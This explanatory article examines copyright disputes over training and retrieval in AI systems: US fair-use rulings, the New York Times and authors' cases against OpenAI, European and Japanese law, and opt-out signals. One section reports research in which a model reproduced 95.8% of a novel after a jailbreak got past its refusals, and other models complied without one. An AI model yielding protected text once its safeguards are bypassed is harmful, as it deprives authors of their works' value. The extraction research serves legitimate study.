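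The two judges disagreed about market harm. Alsup thought copyright doesn't prevent competition from new, non-infringing works, and compared training a model to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Chhabria thought a model was different because it could produce countless competing works at very little cost. If a reader buys a machine-written romance instead of a human-written one, the human author loses a sale even though the new book copies no sentences. He called this harm market dilution. The plaintiffs in his case had barely argued it and had too little evidence, so it didn't change the result.

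The disagreement affects far more works than memorisation does. On Alsup's view, a newspaper has to show that a model's answers copy its wording, while on Chhabria's it might succeed by showing that a model trained on its articles can write enough substitutes to ruin the market for them. Chhabria conceded that no court had decided a case on his theory before. Neither decision binds the judge in New York.

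### The OpenAI litigation

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan is now handling that case along with many others. The news plaintiffs are the Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, The Intercept, the Center for Investigative Reporting and Ziff Davis. The other main group is the Authors Guild and thirteen authors, including John Grisham, Jodi Picoult and George R.R. Martin, along with some of the authors' own companies. The dispute covers seven models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. OpenAI has since released more capable models than these.

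On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each moved for summary judgment, a ruling without trial where the material facts are not in dispute. PPC Land reports that 10.8 million articles are at issue. The authors' motion was docketed a day later, and the two sides in the news cases responded to each other's motions on 23 October. Stein had not ruled by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* on the outside briefs that OpenAI was citing in its support.

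In its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI argues against the news publishers that it used their articles to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, whereas journalists wrote them to engage human readers. It adds that nobody owns facts and that some of the works contain little else, such as a page of sports results from 1941. OpenAI also doubts that old articles compete with a chatbot. More than 95% of the Times's works in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds appeared before 1981. An economist retained by OpenAI found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the publishers' sites less. OpenAI makes separate arguments for Browse, the feature that lets ChatGPT read web pages when it answers.

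The publishers reply that copying articles to train models serves the same purpose as the articles, delivering news to readers. They point out that OpenAI copied the articles whole, and they argue that the defendants must disprove market harm. They also say the defendants' experts admitted that the models did not need news content to generalise. The authors make a similar argument about books. In *Warhol* (2023) the Supreme Court required a copier to justify its use of the particular work it took. The authors say that OpenAI may have needed an enormous amount of text, but it has not shown why that text had to include their novels when so many books are out of copyright.

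This argument goes too far when applied to a single work. A developer could drop almost any one document without noticing, so no document would ever count as necessary, even if the whole collection were. In *Bartz*, Alsup answered that if training reasonably needs a great many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using any other. The argument is stronger against a whole category, such as every novel still in copyright, because a developer can test how a model performs when trained without it.

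The authors also have evidence of purpose that the California plaintiffs lacked. According to the Authors Guild, the head of OpenAI's work on writing quality posted in 2025, while Martin was suing the company, that he wanted his research to get GPT models to finish Martin's fantasy series. Under *Kadrey*, the result could differ if a developer had designed its model to produce competing books. But one employee's posts don't prove a corporate plan, and most of the internal documents the authors cite are redacted.

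### Twenty-four matches in 20 million conversations

OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim matches. The experts on both sides ran other tests too, with these results according to OpenAI's two briefs:

| Test | Who ran it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search for news articles in 20 million conversations | OpenAI's expert | 24 verbatim matches, or 0.00012% |
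| Several other analyses of news text in user chats | Publishers' experts | Rates from 0.000002% to 0.00011% |
| Search for the authors' books in the same 20 million conversations | OpenAI's expert | 14 verbatim or nearly verbatim matches; the longest had 122 words |
| Search for the books in 108 million conversations | Authors' side | 31 matches |
| More than 9,400 hostile prompts about 19 articles | OpenAI's expert | On average, 2.3% of the text |
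| More than 250 million prompts, some to non-public models | Experts for the Times, Daily News and Ziff Davis | Parts of under 2.6% of the articles, and on average under 4.4% of each |
| 5.3 million prompts, nearly all quoting the books | Authors' expert | Success in 0.53% of attempts; the longest run was 1,899 words from *A Game of Thrones* |

In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (The New York Times, 2026), the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample because the company failed to preserve other output logs, in breach of court orders. They also want the court to find that the full logs would have shown substantial and systematic reproduction. The New York Times (2026) also reported that a lawyer for the Daily News accused OpenAI of spending two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data and logs.

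Missing logs could bias a sample if users who extracted articles were more likely to delete their chats. But the publishers' own experts found rates no higher than OpenAI's, so the lost conversations would have to differ greatly from the surviving ones to change the result. Small percentages can also mean large numbers, since a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 verbatim matches at OpenAI's rate. The forced extractions recovered parts of under 2.6% of the articles, which could still be more than 200,000 articles if those three plaintiffs own most of the 10.8 million.

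The figure of 24 is good evidence of what ordinary users receive but poor evidence of what the weights contain, because the conversation logs show only how often text got past OpenAI's defences. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text. It also screens answers with a bloom filter, a compact index that can quickly tell whether a passage probably belongs to a stored list. To fill that index, OpenAI tested which training passages its models were more likely to repeat.

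### Whether outputs count against training

The US government is not a party to the litigation, but on 1 September the Department of Justice filed a *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) asking Stein to reject any argument that training language models on copyrighted texts violates copyright law. In addition to its legal reasons, the Department argues that licence fees would favour the largest technology companies and the oldest publishers, and would handicap American developers against foreign rivals.

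The Department's legal argument considers each use separately. Training shows nothing to the public, so it cannot supply a substitute for an article. If a model later reproduces one, a court can judge that output separately. On this view, Chhabria was wrong to treat training and outputs as a single use. The Department adds that a competing work causes the relevant kind of harm only if it is substantially similar to the original. It recalls that Joan Didion typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked, and argues that by Chhabria's logic she would have owed Hemingway damages for every book she later wrote.

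The authors reject the comparison with a human learner because a model can generate unlimited text in minutes and at a fraction of the cost. This is a difference in the amount of competition, which is relevant because the fourth fair use factor covers what would happen if the conduct became widespread. The Department answers that the competition must still involve protected expression, however much of it there is.

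The proposed separation of training from outputs has another weakness. The Department defends training by citing uses of models such as writing stories and composing songs, but those benefits reach the public only through outputs. If a court may count them in favour of training, it is hard to see why it should ignore the damage outputs do to authors' sales. The argument about similarity is stronger because it would exclude dilution even if a court considered training and outputs together.

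OpenAI and the authors each divide the process in the way that helps their case. OpenAI wants the court to treat downloading and training as one transformative use and to leave claims about particular outputs for later. The authors want the court to judge downloading alone, as piracy, but to judge training together with the books that models can write. *Google Books* supports treating downloading and training as one use, although Google scanned books that libraries had supplied, while OpenAI took some from a pirate site. It also supports judging training together with outputs, because the court examined what users could see before it approved the project. OpenAI's own defence of training also depends on outputs, since it relies on how rarely its models repeat their sources.

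In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, the first federal appeals ruling on AI training and fair use, the Third Circuit ruled against the developer (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026). ROSS had built a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, taking many of their questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short editorial summaries of points of law. Each memo paired a question with passages from court opinions, labelled from great to irrelevant. The trained system answered users with passages from the opinions, which nobody owns. The court held on 29 September that ROSS, an aspiring direct competitor, had used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose and that this was not fair use.

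ROSS lost even though its product displayed public-domain text. The decision is hard to reconcile with the idea that training is harmless whenever the system outputs no protected text. It is weaker authority on the models in the OpenAI litigation, because ROSS's system generated no new text and competed directly with the source of its training data. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that its case is distinguishable. Commentators disagree about the ruling. Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), written for a group that represents copyright owners, treats it as a warning to those defendants, while Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls it a disservice to fair use.

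Before that decision, Thomson Reuters told the Third Circuit that the Department's statement did not support ROSS's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*. After it, ROSS asked the full court to rehear the case. *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court refused on 2 December and that ROSS's lawyers plan to go to the Supreme Court.

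### Munich and London on the weights themselves

These American rulings were about the copies developers made before and during training. In November 2025, two European courts considered whether the model itself contained copies, and they reached opposite conclusions a week apart.

In London, Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had unlawfully imported. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an intangible thing, such as a set of weights, could be an infringing copy. But she held that a model that has never stored or reproduced the works is not an infringing copy. Training exposed Stable Diffusion's weights to Getty's photographs but did not store the photographs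 in them. She later gave Getty permission to appeal.

In Munich, GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. ChatGPT had reproduced them largely word for word in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular text and that the user's prompt causes the output. The regional court disagreed. It concluded that the model had fixed the lyrics in its weights, because they had been in the training data and the answers matched them too closely for coincidence. The court considered it irrelevant that the weights held the lyrics only as probabilities spread across many numbers, since the law already covers works that people need a machine to perceive.

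The European exception for text and data mining allows people to copy works in order to analyse them by computer. The Munich court held that the exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare a dataset, but not the storage of lyrics in the model during training, because this goes beyond analysis and affects the songwriters' ability to earn from the lyrics. OpenAI could appeal against the judgment.

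The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. They applied different statutes to different facts, and the London court made no finding that the model could reproduce Getty's photographs. A consistent rule would treat weights as a copy of only those works that someone can extract from them in recognisable form. This rule also fits the American statute's definition of a copy. Under it, a model could be a copy of one song but not of another by the same writer, so a court would need evidence about each work.

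### What researchers can extract

A model cannot store all its training text, but it has plenty of room to store some passages. The example in the opening section has 3.8 billion weights and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, or about 870 tokens for each weight.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested whether models had memorized passages from books. They moved through each book, gave a model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. For Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, the probability was above one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. The test is demanding because a model must give each correct token a probability of about 98.6% to have an even chance of getting 50 right in a row (0.986^50 ≈ 0.5).

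Most models had memorised little of most books. The memorised share of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, was 0.13%. Chhabria's finding that Llama would not output more than 50 words from the plaintiffs' books is therefore compatible with heavy memorisation of a more famous book. This variation complicates class actions, because how much a model has memorised of one author's work is a poor guide to how much it has memorised of another's.

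In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial systems with their safeguards on. They gave each model the opening of a book and asked it to continue. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak, a prompt altered to get around a model's refusals, and reproduced 76.8% and 70.3% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed a jailbreak and then reproduced 95.8%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 took far more attempts and stopped after 4%.

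These shares can't be compared with the 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* that OpenAI cites. OpenAI's figure is the longest unbroken run, while the others are totals across many passages. A model could have memorised most of a book and still produce only short unbroken runs if it got a word wrong every few pages.

### Learning and copying in the same process

Developers often say that a model learns from texts and does not copy them, which fairly describes the weights for most documents but not for works like the first Harry Potter book. The bridge article from the opening section, published once, would probably leave nothing that anyone could recover. By OpenAI's own account of memorisation, however, a model learns a passage that appears hundreds of times in the training data as a common pattern, as it would a proverb. OpenAI concedes that nothing in pre-training distinguishes idioms from popular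 copyrighted passages, so the same updates store both.

The American fair use defence can survive this. Alsup assumed that the weights held copies and still found training fair, because the copied text didn't reach users. But memorisation weakens one part of the defence, the claim that the developer took only unprotected patterns and facts. For a heavily memorised book, the developer also has to justify keeping the protected expression, and the case then depends on how well it stops that expression from reaching users.

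OpenAI uses two kinds of safeguards. Removing duplicates and adjusting the training procedure reduce what the weights store, while refusals and filters keep stored text from reaching the user. An American judge concerned with lost sales could accept either kind. A court that follows the Munich ruling would be concerned with the copy in the weights, which only the first kind can prevent.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, filters offer little protection even under the American approach. Anyone who downloads Llama can run it without filters, and Cooper and colleagues directly measured what it had memorized. If its weights are legally a copy of a novel, publishing them distributes that novel, and the developer would have to defend the distribution as a separate use.

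The classification also affects what a court can order. US law allows judges to have infringing copies destroyed. This is simple for a folder of pirated books, but for weights it could mean destroying a whole model over a few memorised works. The Department of Justice wants to rule this out and argues that a tiny share of anomalous outputs cannot justify a remedy that threatens training itself. A narrower order could require the developer to stop the model from outputting the memorised passages, which is cheap but leaves the copy in the weights. It could instead require retraining the model without those passages, which removes the copy but at a cost that may be out of proportion to the harm.

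## Copyright and retrieving documents at answer time

A retrieval system makes new copies of documents whenever it needs them for an answer. It leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the dispute over whether weights are a copy does not apply. The copies are easier to trace than those made for training, because the system picks a particular article for a particular question and usually links to it. Judges and officials in several countries have begun to treat this copying separately from training and have tended to be stricter about it.

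### From question to answer

OpenAI gave ChatGPT access to the web in early 2023 because the model otherwise had no information about events after its training data ended. OpenAI calls this feature Browse in its brief against the news publishers. Browse first turns the user's question into a search query, adding details the user left out. For example, "When does MoMA open today" becomes a search for the New York museum's opening hours on a stated date.

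PPC Land describes the next steps, based on the same brief. The query goes to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links and short snippets. ChatGPT uses these to select pages that might help, then requests those pages. Browse picks out a relevant excerpt from each page, and the model writes an answer based on the excerpts, with links to the sources.

If a reader asks why the bridge in the opening section's example is shut, the newspaper's article goes through these steps:

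| Step | What happens | Copy of the article | What the user sees of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indexing, done beforehand | Microsoft's crawler visits the newspaper's site and adds the page to Bing's index | Yes, at Microsoft | Nothing |
| Search query | ChatGPT rewrites the question | None | Nothing |
| Search results | Bing sends OpenAI a link and a snippet | A line or two | Nothing yet |
| Page fetch | OpenAI requests the page from the newspaper's server | The text of the page | Nothing |
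| Excerpt | Browse selects the relevant part and puts it in the context | A second, shorter copy | Nothing |
| Answer | The model writes a reply from several excerpts | Only if the reply keeps the reporter's expression | The reply and a link |
| Storage | The provider saves the conversation | Whatever the provider keeps | The old reply |

An ordinary search engine also crawls pages, indexes them and shows snippets. A chatbot differs in the later steps, when it fetches an article and writes an answer that the user may read instead of the article.

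US law counts something as a copy only if it lasts for more than a transitory period. In 2008 the Second Circuit held that a cable company did not copy television programmes by holding each piece in a buffer for about a second. A chatbot company can't rely on that ruling, because a fetched article must stay in memory at least until the model has written its answer, and longer if the provider saves what it retrieved. OpenAI defends Browse on other grounds, arguing that the copying is fair use and that the publishers impliedly licensed it.

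### Reading in training and reading on request

OpenAI describes pre-training and Browse together in the introduction to its brief, saying that in both, the model "draws on what it has read" to answer questions in its own words. But in its legal argument about Browse, OpenAI describes the copying as separate from pre-training and defends it separately.

The two descriptions are compatible, since the first is about answers and the second about copies, but they help OpenAI in different ways. If Browse is another kind of reading, OpenAI can rely on the rulings that found training highly transformative. If its copying is separate from training, a loss on Browse need not affect the defence of training, which matters far more to the company. Courts already assess fair use separately for each use, which seems right here because OpenAI made the two sets of copies at different times and for different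 reasons.

The comparison with reading is weakest when it comes to why the copy is made. OpenAI's defence of pre-training depends on each article mattering little among billions of documents, but Browse selects an article because it contains what the user wants to know. The brief reproduces a conversation from 26 September 2024 in which a user asked when Hurricane Helene would make landfall, a question that newspapers publish hurricane stories to answer.

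OpenAI replies that the purposes still differ, because Browse is an interactive research tool that extracts facts and gives the user an original response. The company relies on decisions that allowed people to copy protected material internally to reach something unprotected inside it. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), for instance, a video game maker copied Sega's code to learn how to make its games run on Sega's console. The court accepted this even though the copying was commercial and covered whole programs.

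These decisions support the page fetch fairly well. If the answer to the bridge question gives only the cracks and the vote, the copy of the article was a way to get facts that anyone may use. The decisions support OpenAI less if the answer also copies the reporter's way of telling the story, because Accolade's finished games contained none of the code it had copied except a little that the console required.

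On the amount taken, OpenAI says Browse uses only a limited excerpt of a page, doesn't display the excerpt, and combines it with material from other pages. The model also limits how many words from one source can appear in an answer. OpenAI's search of 20 million chats presumably gives some check on this, if the sample includes answers from Browse. The longest verbatim passages anyone identified in users' chats were 29 and 43 words long. But a search for verbatim text can't detect close paraphrases, and the publishers also complain of close summaries.

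OpenAI adds that in over 96% of the instances where the publishers say Browse made an infringing copy, it only received a search result with a snippet from Bing and never contacted the publisher's site. This is a good defense for those instances, because a snippet is very short and OpenAI used it only to decide which pages were relevant. It does little to defend the remaining instances, under 4%, in which Browse could have read the article and written from it. The percentage alone also doesn't show how many of those instances there were.

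On market harm, OpenAI relies on *Google Books* to argue that losing a visit because ChatGPT supplied a fact counts no more than losing a book sale because a snippet supplied one. But Google had designed its snippets to be poor substitutes for the books. It turned them off for dictionaries, cookbooks and collections of short poems, where one snippet might be all the searcher wanted. A 750-word news story is closer to a recipe than to a novel in this respect, and Browse is meant to satisfy the user completely.

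### Publishers who did not block the crawler

The implied licence argument applies to Browse, not to pre-training. A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors, known as crawlers, should not access. Crawlers identify themselves by name, and OpenAI gave the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT users its own name, ChatGPT-User. It disclosed the name in March 2023, along with instructions for blocking the crawler. According to PPC Land, two lines in the file would have been enough to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper did not block the crawler for nearly a year. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. Most of the other dates are redacted.

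OpenAI argues that the publishers consented to any copying that took place before they blocked it. It relies mainly on *Field v. Google* (2006). The writer in that case knew how to keep his pages out of Google's cache, which stored copies that users could open, but chose not to. The court held that his silence licensed the copies. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a service that sent customers excerpts of news stories made a similar argument, and a judge in the New York district where the OpenAI cases are pending rejected it. OpenAI says that case differs because the judge understood robots.txt to be a single switch for all crawling, whereas OpenAI lets publishers refuse different uses by name.

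The Times's delay makes the argument for consent stronger against it than against a small local paper that had never heard of ChatGPT-User. But consent to a visit isn't clearly consent to every later use of the page. In *Field*, the user saw a copy of the page, labelled as Google's stored version and linked to the original. In March 2023, a publisher could only guess how closely ChatGPT's answers would follow its articles.

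The argument also doesn't fit the facts well, because the publishers' failure to block OpenAI's crawler is evidence of consent mainly for the few fetched pages, and only for the period before each block. Blocking that crawler, ChatGPT-User, would have stopped the page fetches but presumably not the snippets, which came from an index that Microsoft's own crawler built. To stop the snippets, a newspaper would have had to remove itself from Bing.

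### Lost visits and lost expression

In their own motion, the publishers challenge retrieval, which they call grounding, but for now only against Microsoft. PPC Land reports that they consider the point not yet ready to be decided against OpenAI, because Judge Stein must first rule on their motion for sanctions over missing chat logs. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, answers questions with help from Bing. The publishers cite Microsoft's internal records, which show that people clicked through to the Times, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis sites less often from Copilot than from ordinary Bing results. The size of the drop is redacted in the public version of the brief. The publishers also quote Microsoft's lead lawyer as saying that a chatbot has the advantage of answering a question, while a search engine returns links to look through.

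The publishers also cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. In 2015 Google collected two pages for every visitor it sent to a site. By June 2025 it collected 18, and OpenAI collected 1,500. These ratios show how little traffic AI companies return, but they probably also count pages collected for training, which would make them poor evidence about retrieval. A randomised study mentioned in PPC Land's related coverage is better evidence. It found that Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, cut clicks to publishers by 39.8%. This result and the OpenAI economist's finding that ChatGPT had no such effect could both be true, because AI Overviews appear where people were already looking for links, while many ChatGPT users are doing something else.

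The publishers have to show that people stay away because the answers supply the publishers' expression. A large fall in visits would not prove this, because answers can also replace visits by supplying facts, which copyright doesn't protect. For example, someone who asks why a bridge is shut and learns that it has cracks no longer needs the newspaper. The publishers' argument that the defendants must disprove harm helps them where the evidence is unclear, but it doesn't extend copyright to facts.

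On 29 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, asked Stein for leave to file a brief supporting neither party. According to Rijo, the Foundation agrees that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. Its opinion is useful because it publishes its text for free reuse, although it also sells technology companies high-volume access to that text and so has some interest in the matter. Its argument also assumes that the answers reproduce the pages, which OpenAI denies. If OpenAI is right, it and the Foundation disagree about much less than it seems.

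The U.S. Copyright Office had drawn a similar line in its 2025 report. It noted that retrieval can involve copying both when an operator fills a database in advance and when the system fetches material for an answer. It thought retrieval was less likely than training to be transformative when the purpose is to summarise or abridge the retrieved works, such as news articles, rather than link to them. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explains that the federal government's later statement in support of OpenAI separates training from outputs. The statement therefore leaves room for the Office's view, which could apply to a chatbot that rewrote today's articles closely enough.

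### When a summary infringes

Under American law, a summary infringes copyright if it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original. Two judges in the same Manhattan court have applied this test to AI summaries of news and reached different results.

In April 2025 Stein dismissed claims by the Center for Investigative Reporting that ChatGPT and Copilot had produced unlawful abridgements of its articles. The examples were bulleted summaries that differed from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure, and works that share only facts and ideas are not substantially similar. OpenAI now cites the ruling as a rejection of the news plaintiffs' claim that its models infringe by summarising facts, and asks Stein to apply the same reasoning to Browse. That is a reasonable reading of the principle, but he ruled on particular examples from one publisher.

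In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon let a similar claim go ahead in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere*. Publishers including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and the Toronto Star accused Cohere, a Canadian company that makes the Command language models, of copying articles for both training and retrieval. Cohere asked her to dismiss the part of the claim about what the publishers call substitutive summaries, answers detailed enough to replace the article, but not the part about word-for-word copies. She refused, because the publishers' examples went well beyond reciting facts. Some lifted phrases directly, and others followed an article's organisation and writing style. She also let trademark claims go ahead over made-up articles that Command's answers attributed to the publishers.

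The rulings are consistent if the summaries differed in how much they copied. A retelling that keeps the order of a story, its emphasis and some of its phrasing copies much more of a reporter's writing than a bulleted list of facts does. McMahon decided only that the publishers had a plausible claim, and Cohere can still dispute the evidence or argue fair use.

An older case from New York, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), supports this distinction. Comline sold English abstracts of Japanese business news. The Second Circuit held that most of the abstracts at issue infringed, because they tracked the articles almost sentence by sentence and presented the facts in the same order. OpenAI cites the decision for the rule that anyone may summarise and recast facts. The court accepted that rule but still ruled against Comline, which suggests that changing every word, as a translation does,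 is not enough to avoid infringement.

Stein reached a different result for fiction in October 2025, when he refused to dismiss the authors' claim over ChatGPT's outputs. He thought a reader could find its detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones* substantially similar to the novel, because it conveyed the plot, characters and themes. Copyright protects these because a novelist invents them, but it doesn't protect facts such as the cracks in a bridge. None of these three rulings depended on whether the summary came from the model's weights or from a retrieved page.

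### The suits against Perplexity

Perplexity runs an answer engine, which searches the web for each question and writes a reply with numbered sources. Retrieval is its main product, so the copyright cases against it concern retrieval, with less argument about training than in the cases against OpenAI.

The *New York Post* and Dow Jones, which publishes *The Wall Street Journal*, sued Perplexity in New York in October 2024. They object to the copies in Perplexity's search index as well as to its answers, and they cite its slogan, "Skip the Links", as evidence that it means to replace their sites. In August 2025 a judge refused Perplexity's request to dismiss the case or move it to California. The ruling was about where Perplexity could be sued and did not decide whether its answers infringe.

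Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025, saying that it gave Merriam-Webster's definition when asked to define "plagiarize". Their case may be easier to prove than a newspaper's, because a dictionary definition is short and a reader who has it rarely needs anything else. The Chicago Tribune and The New York Times also sued in December 2025. Perplexity's general defence is that it indexes public web pages and cites them, and that nobody can own facts.

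Citing a source doesn't make copying lawful in the United States. A link may affect the analysis of market harm if readers follow it, but the publishers' evidence is that few do. Attribution can also create liability. Dow Jones makes a trademark claim against Perplexity, like the one in *Cohere*, for crediting invented passages to Dow Jones's newspapers.

### Like Company v. Google

The European Union's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on retrieval, but a case is pending. A publisher of advertising-funded Hungarian news sites, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest over the chatbot Gemini. It relies on a right that the EU gave press publishers in 2019 over the online use of their publications by internet services, rather than on copyright in its articles. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice whether training a model or answering users' questions can infringe that right.

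An advocate general advises the court before it decides, and Maciej Szpunar did so on 3 November 2026. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he treats retrieval, but not training, as an online use of a press publication. He regards the questions about training as hypothetical because nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He answers them anyway, but warns that some of these views are provisional. In his view, developers may generally train on protected works under the exception for text and data mining. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, notes that developers must still have lawful access and may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries.

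Szpunar's test for retrieval is the main part of the opinion. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, infringement depends on two things:

1. whether the chatbot reached the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective barrier such as a paywall;
2. whether the answer only relates the facts, or reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original.

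In Rijo's reading (*Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, 2026), either one is enough to infringe. The first concerns how the system obtained the text, so it can be met even if the answer contains only facts. The second combines two questions that American courts consider separately: whether the answer resembles the article and whether it replaces it. Under this second test, Gemini could report the cracks and the vote even if no reader then visited the newspaper's site, but it could not retell the reporter's account of the council meeting so closely that nobody had any reason to open the article.

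Like Company's example probably doesn't show that Gemini reproduced its work. Its site had reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked Gemini to summarise the article, Gemini described a 25-metre pool and critics' objections, neither of which was in the article. An answer that makes things up may harm a publisher's reputation, but it hardly reproduces the publisher's expression.

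Accounts of that answer vary. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the Hungarian court described the case as concerning text partly identical to the publisher's. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a paper funded by Google, Bonadio (2026) describes the answer as an accurate summary and argues that short paraphrases produced by retrieval fall outside the publishers' right. Szpunar gives paraphrase less protection, holding that rewording an article does not by itself make an answer lawful if the article's form of expression is still recognisable.

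Szpunar also rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to use articles they put online for free. OpenAI's version of the argument is narrower, because it relies on a crawler that publishers knew about and could refuse, but the difference in approach is large. He would also hold the provider responsible for infringing answers if they are inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective measures to prevent them. Google could not then avoid responsibility by blaming a user who asked for a summary.

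Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) presented the opinion as bad news for the company. The outcome looks more mixed, because Google would win on training and probably on the dolphin question. Among academics, the European Copyright Society urged the court to be cautious because the case might set the rules for both training and outputs. After the hearing in March, Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright*, objected to some of Szpunar's questions and asked whether the usual separation between inputs and outputs was about to end. Szpunar keeps them separate in his opinion.

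Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found. This is a serious practical objection, since a right to refuse retrieval does little for a small publisher that depends on Google for its readers. It is a weaker objection to the legal test, because a court can decide whether an answer copies an article without knowing what a licence would cost.

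The opinion does not bind the judges, though they often follow such advice. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* lists the case as still under deliberation.

### Japan's test of enjoyment

Article 30-4 of Japan's copyright law allows people to use a work without permission if their purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in it nor to let others enjoy them, unless the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. This usually covers training, because the work is used to adjust a model's weights rather than to give someone pleasure or instruction.

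The Agency for Cultural Affairs' 2024 guidance on AI applies the same test to retrieval. If an operator copies works into a database so that the system can output all or part of their creative expression, one purpose of the copying is enjoyment, and Article 30-4 doesn't apply. The operator may then be able to rely on Article 47-5, which was written with search engines in mind. It lets a service display small parts of works alongside its results and make the copies needed to do so. The use must be minor, judged by factors such as the share of the work shown. It must also accompany the results, remain secondary to them, and not unreasonably harm the copyright owner.

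A list of links with a line from each article fits Article 47-5 easily. An answer that reports facts in new words may need no exception, because it contains no protected expression, though the operator still has to justify the copies used to produce it. An answer that gives the substance of an article in its own phrases is hard to call minor. The guidance is not binding, but Japanese courts could address these points in lawsuits against Perplexity. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* sued the company in Tokyo in August 2025, asking for about 2.2 billion yen over some 120,000 articles. Nikkei and the *Asahi Shimbun* sued later that month.

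### Mechanism or competition

Suppose two chatbots give the same three-paragraph answer about the bridge, one having learned the story in training and the other having just fetched the article. If the answer follows the article closely, an American court would compare the same words with the same article in both cases. Copying would be easier to prove against the second chatbot, because its logs may show which page it fetched, but the similarity would be the same. If the answer contains only facts, neither chatbot infringes by giving it. Competition with the source therefore explains most of the stricter treatment of retrieval. Training can support millions of uses that have nothing to do with the bridge article, whereas an answer written from that article is likely to interest the people who would otherwise have read it.

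The mechanism still has some legal effect of its own. In Szpunar's analysis, only the second chatbot makes an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right would not cover the first one's training. Bypassing a paywall to fetch a page can infringe regardless of what the answer contains. The implied licence defence also depends on the mechanism, because a publisher can refuse a visit today but not one that a training crawler made years ago.

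Courts also have less reason to hesitate over ruling against retrieval than against training, because the remedy can be simpler. A judge who finds that a chatbot's answers infringe can order the company to stop fetching a newspaper's pages or to shorten the answers it writes from them. The company could comply quickly and keep its model, which an order against training might not allow.

A rule based only on the mechanism would be easy to avoid. An operator could turn a newspaper's archive into one of the trained caches described earlier, which hold the effect of a document in a separate file. The system could then answer questions for months without fetching a page or changing the model's weights, and readers would get much the same answers as from retrieval. A rule based on what the answers take from the articles would cover both systems.

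Such a rule would still leave much of publishers' losses uncovered. OpenAI describes a user who has ChatGPT read fifty sources about hurricanes and return the key facts with links. If ChatGPT writes the report in new words, it may take no protected expression from the sources. But the publishers have still served fifty pages to software that doesn't view advertisements or buy subscriptions. Under the tests that Stein and Szpunar have set out, copyright and the press publishers' right would give them little or nothing in return.

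## Opt-out signals that separate training, AI use and search

Copyright gives a publisher little help when a chatbot takes only the facts from its pages, so some publishers would rather refuse such use in advance. They can post an opt-out signal on their websites, a statement that software reads before it copies or uses anything. The signal has to be short, and a newspaper's web editor and a crawler's programmer have to understand it the same way. Since January 2025, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has been trying to define the terms for it. The group began by distinguishing between training a model and using one, but has found that distinction hard to apply to search engines.

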